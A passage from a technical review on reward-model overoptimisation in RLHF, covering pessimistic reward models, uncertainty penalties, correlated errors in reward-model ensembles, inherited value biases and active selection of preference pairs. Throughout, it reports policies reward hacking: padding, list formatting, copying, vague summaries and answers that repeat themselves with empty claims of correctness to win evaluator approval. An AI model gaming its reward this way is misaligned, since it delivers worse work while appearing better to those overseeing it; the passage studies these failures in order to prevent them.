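Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build caution into the reward model itself. They first train it on preference pairs in the usual way, then fine-tune it to minimise

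(average reward of best-of-n responses − average reward of reference responses) + β × prediction loss.

The term in brackets lowers the scores of the responses that the reward model itself would select. The prediction loss counteracts this where the preference data show that such responses are good, so scores fall most easily where the data contain no evidence about the responses' quality. In this formula, a smaller β makes the reward model's scores more conservative.

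On a summarisation task, this fine-tuning raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy against the cautious reward model using PPO with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from its starting point but generally matched or beat methods that train directly on preference pairs. A large KL divergence therefore does not always indicate overoptimisation, and a policy trained against a sufficiently cautious reward model may not need a KL penalty.

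Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a different measure of unfamiliarity in best-of-n sampling. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When selecting a response, they penalise each candidate by the network's squared prediction error, which should be large for unusual responses.

They tested the method on reasoning problems with known answers, which avoids the risk that a gold model shares the proxy's errors. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct, first at the best number of samples and then at 512. The small network was trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

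| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best. The reward model's scores made the selection worse on those sets, so the results partly show the benefit of trusting a poor reward model less. They don't show how much the penalty would help a good reward model.

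*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. GRPO draws several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. In the paper's example of four responses, a padded answer wrongly gets 20 points and a good answer gets 8. The average is 9, so training strongly encourages the padded answer (advantage +1.66) and slightly discourages the good one (−0.15).

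Their remedy multiplies each advantage by

σ_signal² / (σ_signal² + σ_noise²),

where σ_noise² measures the uncertainty of that response's reward and σ_signal² estimates how much the true rewards vary within the group. An uncertain response therefore has little influence in either direction. This is milder than subtracting a penalty, which can turn a positive advantage negative and push the policy away from the response. An exploit with a reduced but positive advantage can still gain ground slowly over many steps.

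Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they never train a policy in their experiments and test only whether the uncertainty estimate identifies accurate rewards. On the least uncertain half of the test responses, the predicted rewards explained 54 to 98 per cent of the variation in the true ratings across three datasets, slightly more than with the best competing method. The uncertainty estimate comes from the spread of ratings in the training data and a calibration set of the same kind. It would matter most when optimisation changes the policy's responses, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may become unreliable then.

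### The cost of caution

Penalising uncertainty can limit the harm from reward-model errors, but the system may still miss the best response. Suppose every response's true quality lies within u of its estimated score r, where u can differ between responses, and the system picks the response with the highest r − u. The chosen response's true quality is at least its own r − u, which is at least the best response's r − u. The best response's r − u is at most 2u below its true quality, so the chosen response is worse than the best by at most twice the best response's u.

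The loss is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best response, however uncertain the others are. This bound does not hold when choosing the response with the highest r, because the loss can also include the uncertainty about the chosen response, which may have been chosen because of a large error. Liu and colleagues derive a similar guarantee for best-of-n selection by the lower limit of a confidence interval. Their guarantee requires the training data to cover the best responses well, but not every possible response.

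If the best response is unfamiliar, its u is large and the guarantee is weak. For example, we can't tell from response B's scores whether four members have scored an exploit too high or one member has scored an unusually good answer too low. If B is really worth 5.5 points, choosing A loses 2.5 points. A policy trained with the penalty will also learn to avoid responses like B, so developers may never collect the labels that would show which explanation is right unless they deliberately look for such responses.

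This loss matters most when the aim is to improve on the training data, because new and better ways of answering are unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues warn that too much caution makes training reject good policies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the minimum and the variance penalty as baselines, and repeats Coste and colleagues' warning that the minimum can reduce performance.

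### Choosing the weight

Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable weights for the variance penalty worked well, and suggested that tuning might be unnecessary. Yu and colleagues found that the weight mattered more. In their tests on GSM8K, a weight of 0 used only the reward model and a weight of 1 used only the penalty.

| Weight | Best accuracy | Accuracy with 512 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
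| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Changing the penalty's weight changed accuracy by about 3 points at the best number of samples and almost 10 points at 512. A developer who tuned the weight under light optimisation might conclude that it hardly matters and choose one too small for heavy optimisation. The measure of uncertainty also mattered. When the small network learned to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy with 512 samples never exceeded 74.9 per cent.

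In these experiments, a gold model or known answers made it possible to compare penalty weights. In ordinary use, a developer has to ask people to judge responses from policies trained with different weights and optimised as strongly as the final system will be. The reward model's own scores are usually highest when the weight is zero, so they can't replace these judgements.

### At least one member has to object

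Suppose a third response, C, scores 6.0, 6.1, 5.9, 6.0 and 6.0, but is really worth 1. Its mean is 6.0, its minimum is 5.9 and its penalised score is 5.998. Every rule ranks it above both A and B. Raising the penalty's weight doesn't help, because that lowers B's score much faster than C's.

The adversary behind the exponential formula has the same limit. It can change how much each member counts but can't introduce a score that no member gave, so its worst case is only the worst case according to the ensemble. Every penalty based on disagreement depends on at least one member scoring the exploited response low enough to outweigh the others' high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits that don't meet this condition.

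*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors of an ensemble's members average out to zero, the gold score of a policy trained on their average reward approaches the best possible score as the ensemble grows. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members, so going from 5 members to 20 halves it. If the members share a bias, adding more of them instead makes the policy converge to the one that the biased reward favours.

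## Why do reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model make the same mistakes?

Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model start with the same features and usually learn from the same preference pairs, so they tend to overrate the same responses. Averaging their scores removes little of this shared error, and measuring how much they disagree detects little of it. Using base models from different developers gives the ensemble more varied features, but it doesn't remove errors that come from the preference data.

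### How correlation limits an ensemble

Suppose each member's score is a response's true quality plus an error with variance s², and the errors of any two members have a correlation of c. If c is positive, each error behaves like a sum of two parts. One part has variance cs² and is identical in every member. The other has variance (1 − c)s² and is independent from member to member. Averaging K members leaves the shared part as it is and divides the variance of the independent part by K, so the mean has an error variance of

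s²(c + (1 − c)/K).

True quality and the shared error are the same for every member, so neither affects the spread of their scores. The expected variance between members is therefore only

s²(1 − c).

If the correlation c between members' errors is 0.8, averaging five members leaves 84 per cent of a single model's error variance, but their disagreement reflects only 20 per cent of that model's variance. A developer who assumed independent errors would divide the 20 per cent by five and conclude that averaging left only 4 per cent, which is too low by a factor of 21.

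The number of independent members that would reduce the error by the same amount is

K/(1 + (K − 1)c).

The table gives this number for an ensemble of five, and the limit it approaches as the ensemble grows, which is 1/c.

| Correlation c | Error variance left in the mean | Error variance shown by disagreement | Equivalent independent members | Limit for a very large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
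| 0 | 20% | 100% | 5 | None |
| 0.5 | 60% | 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 20% | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 96% | 5% | 1.04 | 1.05 |

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for how an ensemble's accuracy depends on the correlation between its models' errors. If one model picks the better of two responses 84 per cent of the time, five such models with independent errors would together be right 99 per cent of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the five would be right 86 per cent of the time, and adding more models would not raise that above 87 per cent.

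Best-of-n sampling makes the remaining error more damaging, because it tends to select responses whose error is large and positive. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the ensemble overrates the selected response by at most

√(2v log n)

on average, where v is the error variance of the mean. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. At n = 100, the limit is 3.03s for a single model and 1.36s for five independent ones. For five models with a correlation of 0.8, it is 2.78s.

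### A shared error leaves no trace in the scores

Suppose five reward models all give long answers two points too many. They would return the same scores if long answers really were two points better and the models had no such error. No statistic calculated from the scores, such as the mean, minimum or variance, can distinguish these cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any error that all the members share, and conclude that detecting such an error requires extra assumptions or outside evidence, such as a human judgement or an answer that a program can check.

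Researchers often use a stronger model, called a gold model, as the outside judge. This can make an ensemble look better than it is, because the judge misses any errors it shares with the ensemble. It can also make the ensemble look worse, because the judge adds errors of its own. If these are independent of the ensemble's errors, they affect every member's measured error equally and can't be distinguished from an error the members share.

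Afrin and Shihab show that using two outside judges can correct for the judges' own errors if those errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's errors. The covariance between the ensemble's errors measured against one judge and its errors measured against the other then equals the true covariance. But suitable judges may be hard to find. The scores of the two judges they tried had a rank correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge was a poor guide to quality.

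### Where shared errors come from

Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model make the same mistakes partly because they start with the same features. If the pretrained model represents two responses almost identically, every reward model fine-tuned from it starts out unable to distinguish them, and a modest amount of fine-tuning may not change that. Using a different fine-tuning seed doesn't help much, because it doesn't change the starting features.

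The preference data is another source of shared mistakes. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, a reward model will learn to favour length, whatever its seed or base model. It will also learn mistakes that annotators make consistently, such as choosing a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. Careless clicks do less harm to an ensemble because they follow no pattern, so different training runs tend to memorise different ones.

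Ensemble members can also extrapolate in the same way. If the training data usually favored longer answers, networks with similar features and the same training method are likely to keep scoring longer answers higher, even at lengths the data doesn't cover.

The table summarises which changes should reduce each kind of shared error.

| Source of the error | New fine-tuning seeds | New preference data | Different base models |
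|---|---|---|---|
| Features from pretraining | Little | Partly, with enough data | Mostly, unless they have the same gap |
| Annotators' consistent biases and mistakes | No | Only if the new annotators don't share them | No |
| Careless labels | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Similar extrapolation | Little | Yes, for responses like those in the new data | Partly |

New preference data here means comparisons made by other people or between other kinds of responses. Bootstrapping only resamples the existing pairs, so each ensemble member still learns the same annotators' biases.

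*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested an ensemble whose members were trained on data with substantially different distributions. In iterated training, developers collect new preference pairs in each round and train a new reward model. The ensemble of these models performed consistently, but training one model on the pairs from every round was the most robust approach. This makes sense if some members were not trained on the pairs that would correct their errors, because averaging reduces those errors without removing them.

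### Five pretrainings and twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues directly tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size used the same architecture and the same collection of web text. They differed only in the random seed, which changed the initial weights and the sample of text each model saw.

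They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. For two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, the reward models learned from human preferences between pairs of responses. For the third, they learned to judge whether a news summary was factually consistent with its source, using labels on single examples.

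The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the same source as the training data, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have considered them interchangeable. At the largest size, they matched an average of 71.4 per cent of human choices between Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The reward models differed much more when used to select responses. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries, then scored its choice with the others. Among the largest models, the selecting model's average score rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the one it selected. Models with the same pretraining gave the selected summaries 2.63, and those with different pretraining gave them 2.35.

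Some of this increase was presumably real, since the reward models do predict human choices. But the models with different pretraining confirmed only 76 per cent of it, while those with the same pretraining confirmed 89 per cent. This suggests that models with the same pretraining share errors that separately pretrained models don't.

Two of the largest reward models gave the highest score to the same summary out of 64 in 43 per cent of cases when they had the same pretraining, and in 26 per cent when they had different pretraining. Chance would give under 2 per cent. During reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between reward models' scores fell as the policy changed. It fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for models with different pretraining.

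### Pretrain and fine-tune ensembles

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. Each member of a pretrain ensemble came from a different pretraining run, while all members of a fine-tune ensemble came from the same one. They judged the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. The table shows how often the response that the largest reward models selected beat an ordinary response from the policy. The ensembles in the table average their members' scores.

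| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Varying only the fine-tuning seed gave less than half of the improvement from varying the pretraining seed on summaries, and about 70 per cent of it on assistant answers. The choice of ensemble members also mattered more than the rule for combining them. With the largest models on summaries, pretrain ensembles won between 88.3 and 90.0 per cent of comparisons and fine-tune ensembles won between 86.7 and 87.3 per cent, whether they used the mean, the median, the minimum or the mean minus the standard deviation.

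The difference was clearer with reinforcement learning. The next table gives the larger model's average score for summaries from policies trained with progressively weaker KL penalties against 770-million-parameter reward models.

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

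When the coefficient fell from 0.03 to 0.01, the policies trained against a single model or a fine-tune ensemble got worse, while the one trained against a pretrain ensemble kept improving. Pretraining diversity didn't always prevent overoptimisation, though. With the smallest reward models, the same change lowered the pretrain ensemble's result from −0.34 to −0.82, and the single model's from −0.46 to −1.78.

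These scores may be too favourable, because the larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single reward models, but its ratings showed more cases in which quality fell during reinforcement learning as the policy moved further from its starting point. The T5 judge had apparently missed some of this decline because it shared the ensembles' errors.

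### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what the policies had learned to write. They found five exploits that even pretrain ensembles didn't prevent:

- The share of assistant answers in list format rose from about 8 per cent in the preference data to about 50 per cent.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled, so the policy was copying more.
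- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries also left out numbers, which made them less specific and therefore harder to contradict.

Policies trained against the individual members showed the same tendencies. The list format was slightly less uniform, reaching about 50 per cent with three of the five members. Training against the average of all five still produced about as many lists as training against those three. On the news summary task, every reward model gave high scores to short, vague summaries, so the members did not disagree in a useful way. This helps explain why ensembles of either kind brought little improvement on that task.

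The preference data explain some of these exploits better than others. The Reddit summaries that annotators preferred were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, and training exaggerated both tendencies. But lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models can't have learned to score lists higher from a simple difference in frequency. They may have associated lists with another quality that annotators did prefer, or they may all have extrapolated some trend in the same direction.

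Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the missing disagreement to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Members usually disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences between models change the rating. Optimisation can move the policy's responses away from that boundary into a region where every member extrapolates to a high score. Suppose three members add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each extra unit of length. Ten extra units raise their scores by 9, 10 and 11 points. They now disagree more, but even the lowest score has risen by 9 points, so taking the minimum wouldn't stop the policy from writing longer answers.

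### Why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic

Coste and colleagues found that ensembles could stop overoptimisation, but in reinforcement learning they did so only when combined with a small KL penalty. The two sets of results therefore agree more than their conclusions do. Several differences between the experiments probably explain the remaining disagreement.

The most important difference between the two studies is the source of the labels. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a gold model both labelled the training pairs and judged the final policies. If the gold model had learned from its annotators to overrate long answers, a proxy that also overrated them was counted as correct. The proxies' remaining errors came from their small size, their limited data and the labels that the researchers had flipped at random, and an ensemble can average out part of these errors. Eisenstein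 and colleagues used human labels, so biases in the labels could become errors shared by the reward models. They used PaLM 2 as a judge, which hadn't been trained on the same labels.

A replication supports the idea that ensembles mostly remove noise. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) trained ensembles of ten small models on fixed text features for responses from three language models. Ensembles again reduced overoptimisation, but the benefit shrank once fewer than 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, because cleaner labels leave less random error for averaging to remove.

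The amount of optimisation also differed. Coste and colleagues trained their policies for 3,000 steps and tracked the gold score during training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient for 20,000 steps, roughly until it stopped changing. Step counts from different set-ups aren't strictly comparable, but longer training gives a policy more time to find responses that every ensemble member overrates. Reading the outputs also mattered, because an average score can keep rising while half the answers turn into lists.

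### Values inherited from the base model

The five T5 models differed only by chance. Base models from different companies also differ in architecture, training text and later tuning, and these differences carry over into the reward models built on them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma.

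The reward models scored single words as answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing instead, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

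The public reward models had different developers and training data, so this comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the base models and found the same pattern in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assigned to the words. Both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions had it, so the pattern began before reward-model training.

They also treated the difference between two base models as a reward. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty also works in reverse, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as the reward that would turn one into the other. Raw ratios give too much importance to words that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted them by the average probability:

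½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is a word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. Suppose one word falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and another rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion. The raw log ratio is much larger for the second word, at 6.9 compared with −1.1. After weighting, the first word scores −0.44 and the second almost exactly zero.

For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, with model sizes ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so using larger base models is unlikely to eliminate it.

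### How far preference data reduce the difference

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. In a run with about 77,000 pairs, the gap in values between the two narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Longer training on the same data would probably not have closed it.

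In a comparison of training sets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it took about 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between reward models based on Llama and Gemma. Reward models based on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma-based ones, and still differed from the other two after training on about 100,000 pairs.

Two public reward models still had a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with LoRA adapters. Full fine-tuning might remove more of the inherited difference, but they didn't test it.

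The base model can also affect how a reward model scores a policy's responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models on responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. If a developer trains a Llama policy against five Llama-based reward models, all five may rank its responses slightly higher than other reward models would.

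These results show that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining. The members of an ensemble built on one base model will therefore share those preferences, and disagreement between members won't reveal them. But neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, and a difference in values doesn't show that two reward models will make different mistakes about a badly written summary. The results also don't establish whether an ensemble built on different base models catches exploits.

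### Errors that survive a change of base model

Preference data can give reward models the same bias even when their base models had different biases. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained seven language models as reward models on data from a Reddit legal advice forum, using upvotes as the preference labels. They put a short sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of a response and measured how the response's ranking changed.

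Before preference training, each base model had its own biases when asked which response was better. For example, one favoured responses labelled as coming from a white person over those from a Hispanic person, while another did the opposite. After training, the reward models had similar biases. They generally favoured the prefix "I am a woman." over "I am a man." and "I am black." over the other racial prefixes.

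The Llama-based reward model preferred a response prefixed with "I am a woman." to the same response without it 98.8 per cent of the time. Adding the prefix only to the worse of two responses cut the model's accuracy from 79 to 61 per cent. The direction of the preference depended on the training data, and reward models trained on Anthropic's dataset, which contains responses written by language models, generally preferred responses with no prefix.

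Kumar and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from the preference data. An ensemble of their reward models would have shared the bias despite having several different base models. This seems to conflict with Christian and colleagues' findings, since the legal-advice forum supplied only on the order of 10,000 examples, whereas Llama and Gemma needed 100,000. The content of the pairs probably matters more than their number. Few comparisons bear on whether love matters more than freedom, so the base model's leaning can survive. The forum's upvotes may have contained strong evidence about something that the prefixes resembled, such as personal detail.

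*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared biases in five finished reward models, each built on Llama, Qwen or DeBERTa (an older Microsoft language model). All five shared some biases. For example, when two answers were equally wrong, every model preferred the one stated directly to the one that began by admitting uncertainty. Adding such an admission to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent.

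All five reward models also favoured answers that agreed with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. The rates for the two Llama-based models were 31 and 58 per cent, so the base model alone doesn't determine the size of this bias.

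The models had opposite biases on length, however. The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, while several newer models penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier bias. The five models' scores would therefore differ much more on an unnecessarily long answer than on a confident wrong one, and an ensemble that penalises disagreement could give the long answer a lower score.

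Results from language models that answer questions directly, without reward-model training, are mixed on how much using models from different developers reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference in error correlation between models of the same family and models of different families. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth only about 1.65 independent ones.

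### Tests of ensembles with different base models

Combining reward models built on different base models can improve benchmark accuracy. *BaseReward* (2025) averaged two reward models that score both images and text, one based on Qwen and the other on InternVL. Adding a third reward model, based on a text-only Qwen model, raised the average score on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. The third model's specialisation in text may explain the gain, as well as the ensemble's diversity. The benchmarks contain fixed responses that nobody had optimised to exploit the ensemble, so they don't test whether it resists such optimisation.

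Afrin and Shihab came closer to a direct test by using best-of-32 sampling. They compared one DeBERTa reward model with the average of four reward models, two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A separate Llama-based reward model judged quality. With responses from two small policies, the ensemble overrated its selections by 33 and 46 per cent less than the single model did, but the gap in quality between the selected responses and the best available response shrank by only 10 and 16 per cent.

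The four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, as measured by the variance of their errors. If the models were equally accurate, the average correlation between their errors would be about 0.56. The true correlation could be lower, because the judge's own errors look like errors that the four models share. It could also be higher if the judge shares some of the models' biases.

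Afrin and Shihab avoided this issue in a second test, which used school mathematics problems whose answers they could check. Averaging the scores of five reward models from the same three families selected a correct solution for 10 per cent of problems, compared with 7.5 per cent for the best single model, a difference that could be due to chance. About 37 per cent of problems had at least one correct solution among the 32 available, so the ensemble usually failed to select a correct solution when there was one. Neither taking the minimum score nor penalising uncertainty did significantly better than averaging.

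These tests suggest that mixed ensembles help somewhat, but they don't isolate the effect of mixing base models. Doing so would require comparing a mixed ensemble with an equally large and equally accurate one built on one base model, and the only single-family ensembles in the first test were pairs of DeBERTa models.

Best-of-32 also applies little optimisation pressure. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested a mixed ensemble in reinforcement learning. Its evaluators were ordinary language models, not reward models trained on preferences. Each evaluator received a solution to a school mathematics problem and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes".

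The first experiments used a single evaluator, the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that was being trained. The model's accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, almost as fast as with a reward based on the true answers. But when training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer many times and to add empty assertions that it was the only logical conclusion.

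Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from the Qwen model itself and three fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again. The policy had learned to produce the same kind of empty reasoning, and most of the evaluators gave it high rewards.

The averaging rule wasn't especially lenient, because taking logarithms gives extra weight to very low probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average reward is −1.16, lower than the −0.69 that results when all four give it 0.5. A single evaluator that gave "Yes" a very low probability could therefore have made the exploit unrewarding. The result may not carry over to trained reward models, but it shows that four base models from different developers can share a weakness that reinforcement learning can exploit.

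A small amount of outside information worked better than the additional evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts returned to the single Qwen evaluator and included the true answer in 10 per cent of its prompts. Accuracy remained stable throughout the longer training. When only 1 per cent of the prompts included the true answer, accuracy declined slightly but didn't collapse.

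## How can uncertainty choose which responses people should compare?

A person's label can expose an error that every ensemble member shares, which no statistic calculated from the members' scores can do. But labels are expensive, and there are too many possible comparisons to label them all. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 pairs, many of which would add little to what the reward model has already learned. An uncertainty estimate can help find the useful pairs.

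### Why collecting labels calls for optimism

When a policy trains against a fixed reward model, an overrated response does lasting damage because the policy learns to produce similar responses and no new label lowers the score. During data collection, an overestimate tends to be corrected after a label or two, because the system shows the response to a person, the person prefers the alternative, and the next update lowers the score. Underestimates are more dangerous here, since a response that is never compared because its score is too low never gets the label that would raise it.

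Suppose again that every response's true quality lies within u of its estimated score r, where u is the uncertainty about that response. Cautious selection, which chooses the highest r − u, gives a response whose true quality is below the best response's by at most twice the best response's u. If we choose the highest r + u instead, the gap is at most twice the chosen response's u. This is because the chosen response's r + u is at least the best response's r + u, and therefore at least the best response's true quality, while the chosen response's true quality is at least its r − u, which is only 2u lower than its r + u.

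When a system chooses responses optimistically, its uncertainty about the chosen response limits its loss. Labeling that response reduces the uncertainty, so the system either picks a good response or collects evidence that it was wrong.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual KL penalty as pessimism of this kind, suited to training on a fixed dataset. It also distinguishes two kinds of data collection. When a chatbot asks its users to compare two answers, as ChatGPT sometimes does, both answers need to be good, but a developer can show paid annotators bad responses as long as the labels improve the final policy.

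### The selection rules on one table

Suppose four ensemble members with a common zero score four responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| X | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Y | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Z | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, picks one member at random and takes the response that this member scores highest. Members 1 and 4 put X first, and members 2 and 3 put W first, so each of these responses has a 50 per cent chance. This selects only one of the two responses to compare. If the other is picked at random from the remaining three, a person compares W with X one time in three, and otherwise compares one of them with Y or Z.

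Double Thompson sampling draws a second ensemble member and uses its highest-scoring response as the second response in the comparison. If both members score the same response highest, the system redraws the second member, and after a set number of failed draws it picks the second response at random. In this example, it selects W and X, the only two responses that any member scores highest.

Another rule selects the pair whose predicted preference has the largest variance across the ensemble members. For Y and Z, the members' score differences are 6, −1, −2 and 5. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these to probabilities that Y wins of 0.998, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.99, with a variance of 0.163. The variance is 0.101 for X and Z and 0.099 for W and X, so the rule selects Y and Z for people to compare, although no member gives either of them its highest score.

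An optimism bonus adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. With a multiple of 1, the totals are 4.58 for X, 3.58 for Y, 3 for W and 2 for Z. Comparing the two highest, X and Y, would be a poor choice because every member scores Y exactly one point below X. All four therefore predict that X wins with probability 0.73, and the label can't show which of them is right. Comparing X with W, whose score is certain, avoids this.

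| Rule | Pair sent to a person |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, random opponent | W and X one time in three, otherwise W or X with Y or Z |
| Double Thompson sampling | W and X |
| Largest variance in predicted preference | Y and Z |
| Optimism bonus, two highest totals | X and Y |
| Optimism bonus, most certain opponent | X and W |

If the person prefers X to W, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of members 1 and 4 from 50 to 81 per cent, and X's average score rises from 3 to 4. If the person prefers W, X's average falls to 2. A label on Y and Z would shift the weights even more, so it can be useful even though both responses are mediocre. But it helps to decide between W and X only because, in this table, the members who are right about one pair are also right about the other. If accuracy on the two pairs were unrelated, the label would make only the scores of Y and Z more accurate,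 and the policy shouldn't produce those responses anyway.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a wide range of plausible score differences doesn't matter if the winner is already clear. Their rule takes half the width of that range, subtracts the size of the estimated difference, and selects the pair with the largest result for labeling. With one standard deviation as the half-width, W and X get 1.58 and Y and Z get 3.54 − 2 = 1.54, so the rule picks W and X. With two standard deviations, it picks Y and Z.

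In one example from their analysis, 99 of 100 unrelated questions have a true score difference of 1, and the other has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that reduces all the ranges equally needs about 10,000 labels to find every winner, while their rule needs about 200. But half of those 200 labels go to the near-tie, where a wrong answer does the least harm. An exact tie would need unlimited labels, so the theory assumes there are none.

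### What the guarantees assume

Theorists usually judge these rules by their regret, which is the true reward of the best response minus the average true reward of the two responses shown. If the best response has a true reward of 3 and the two shown have true rewards of 3 and 1, the regret is 1.

Optimism limits regret if uncertainty shrinks quickly. With a single unknown quantity, u typically falls in proportion to 1/√n after n labels. If u is 1/√n, the total loss over T rounds is at most about 4√T, or an average of 4/√T per round. This average limit is 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000.

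A reward model has many more unknowns. Zhao and Jun give d/√T as the typical rate in earlier guarantees, where d is the number of features and T is the number of labels. With 4,096 features and no other constants, this rate falls below 1 only after about 17 million labels. Such a guarantee shows that a method works eventually, but it gives almost no information about how many labels the method saves when developers can afford only tens of thousands.

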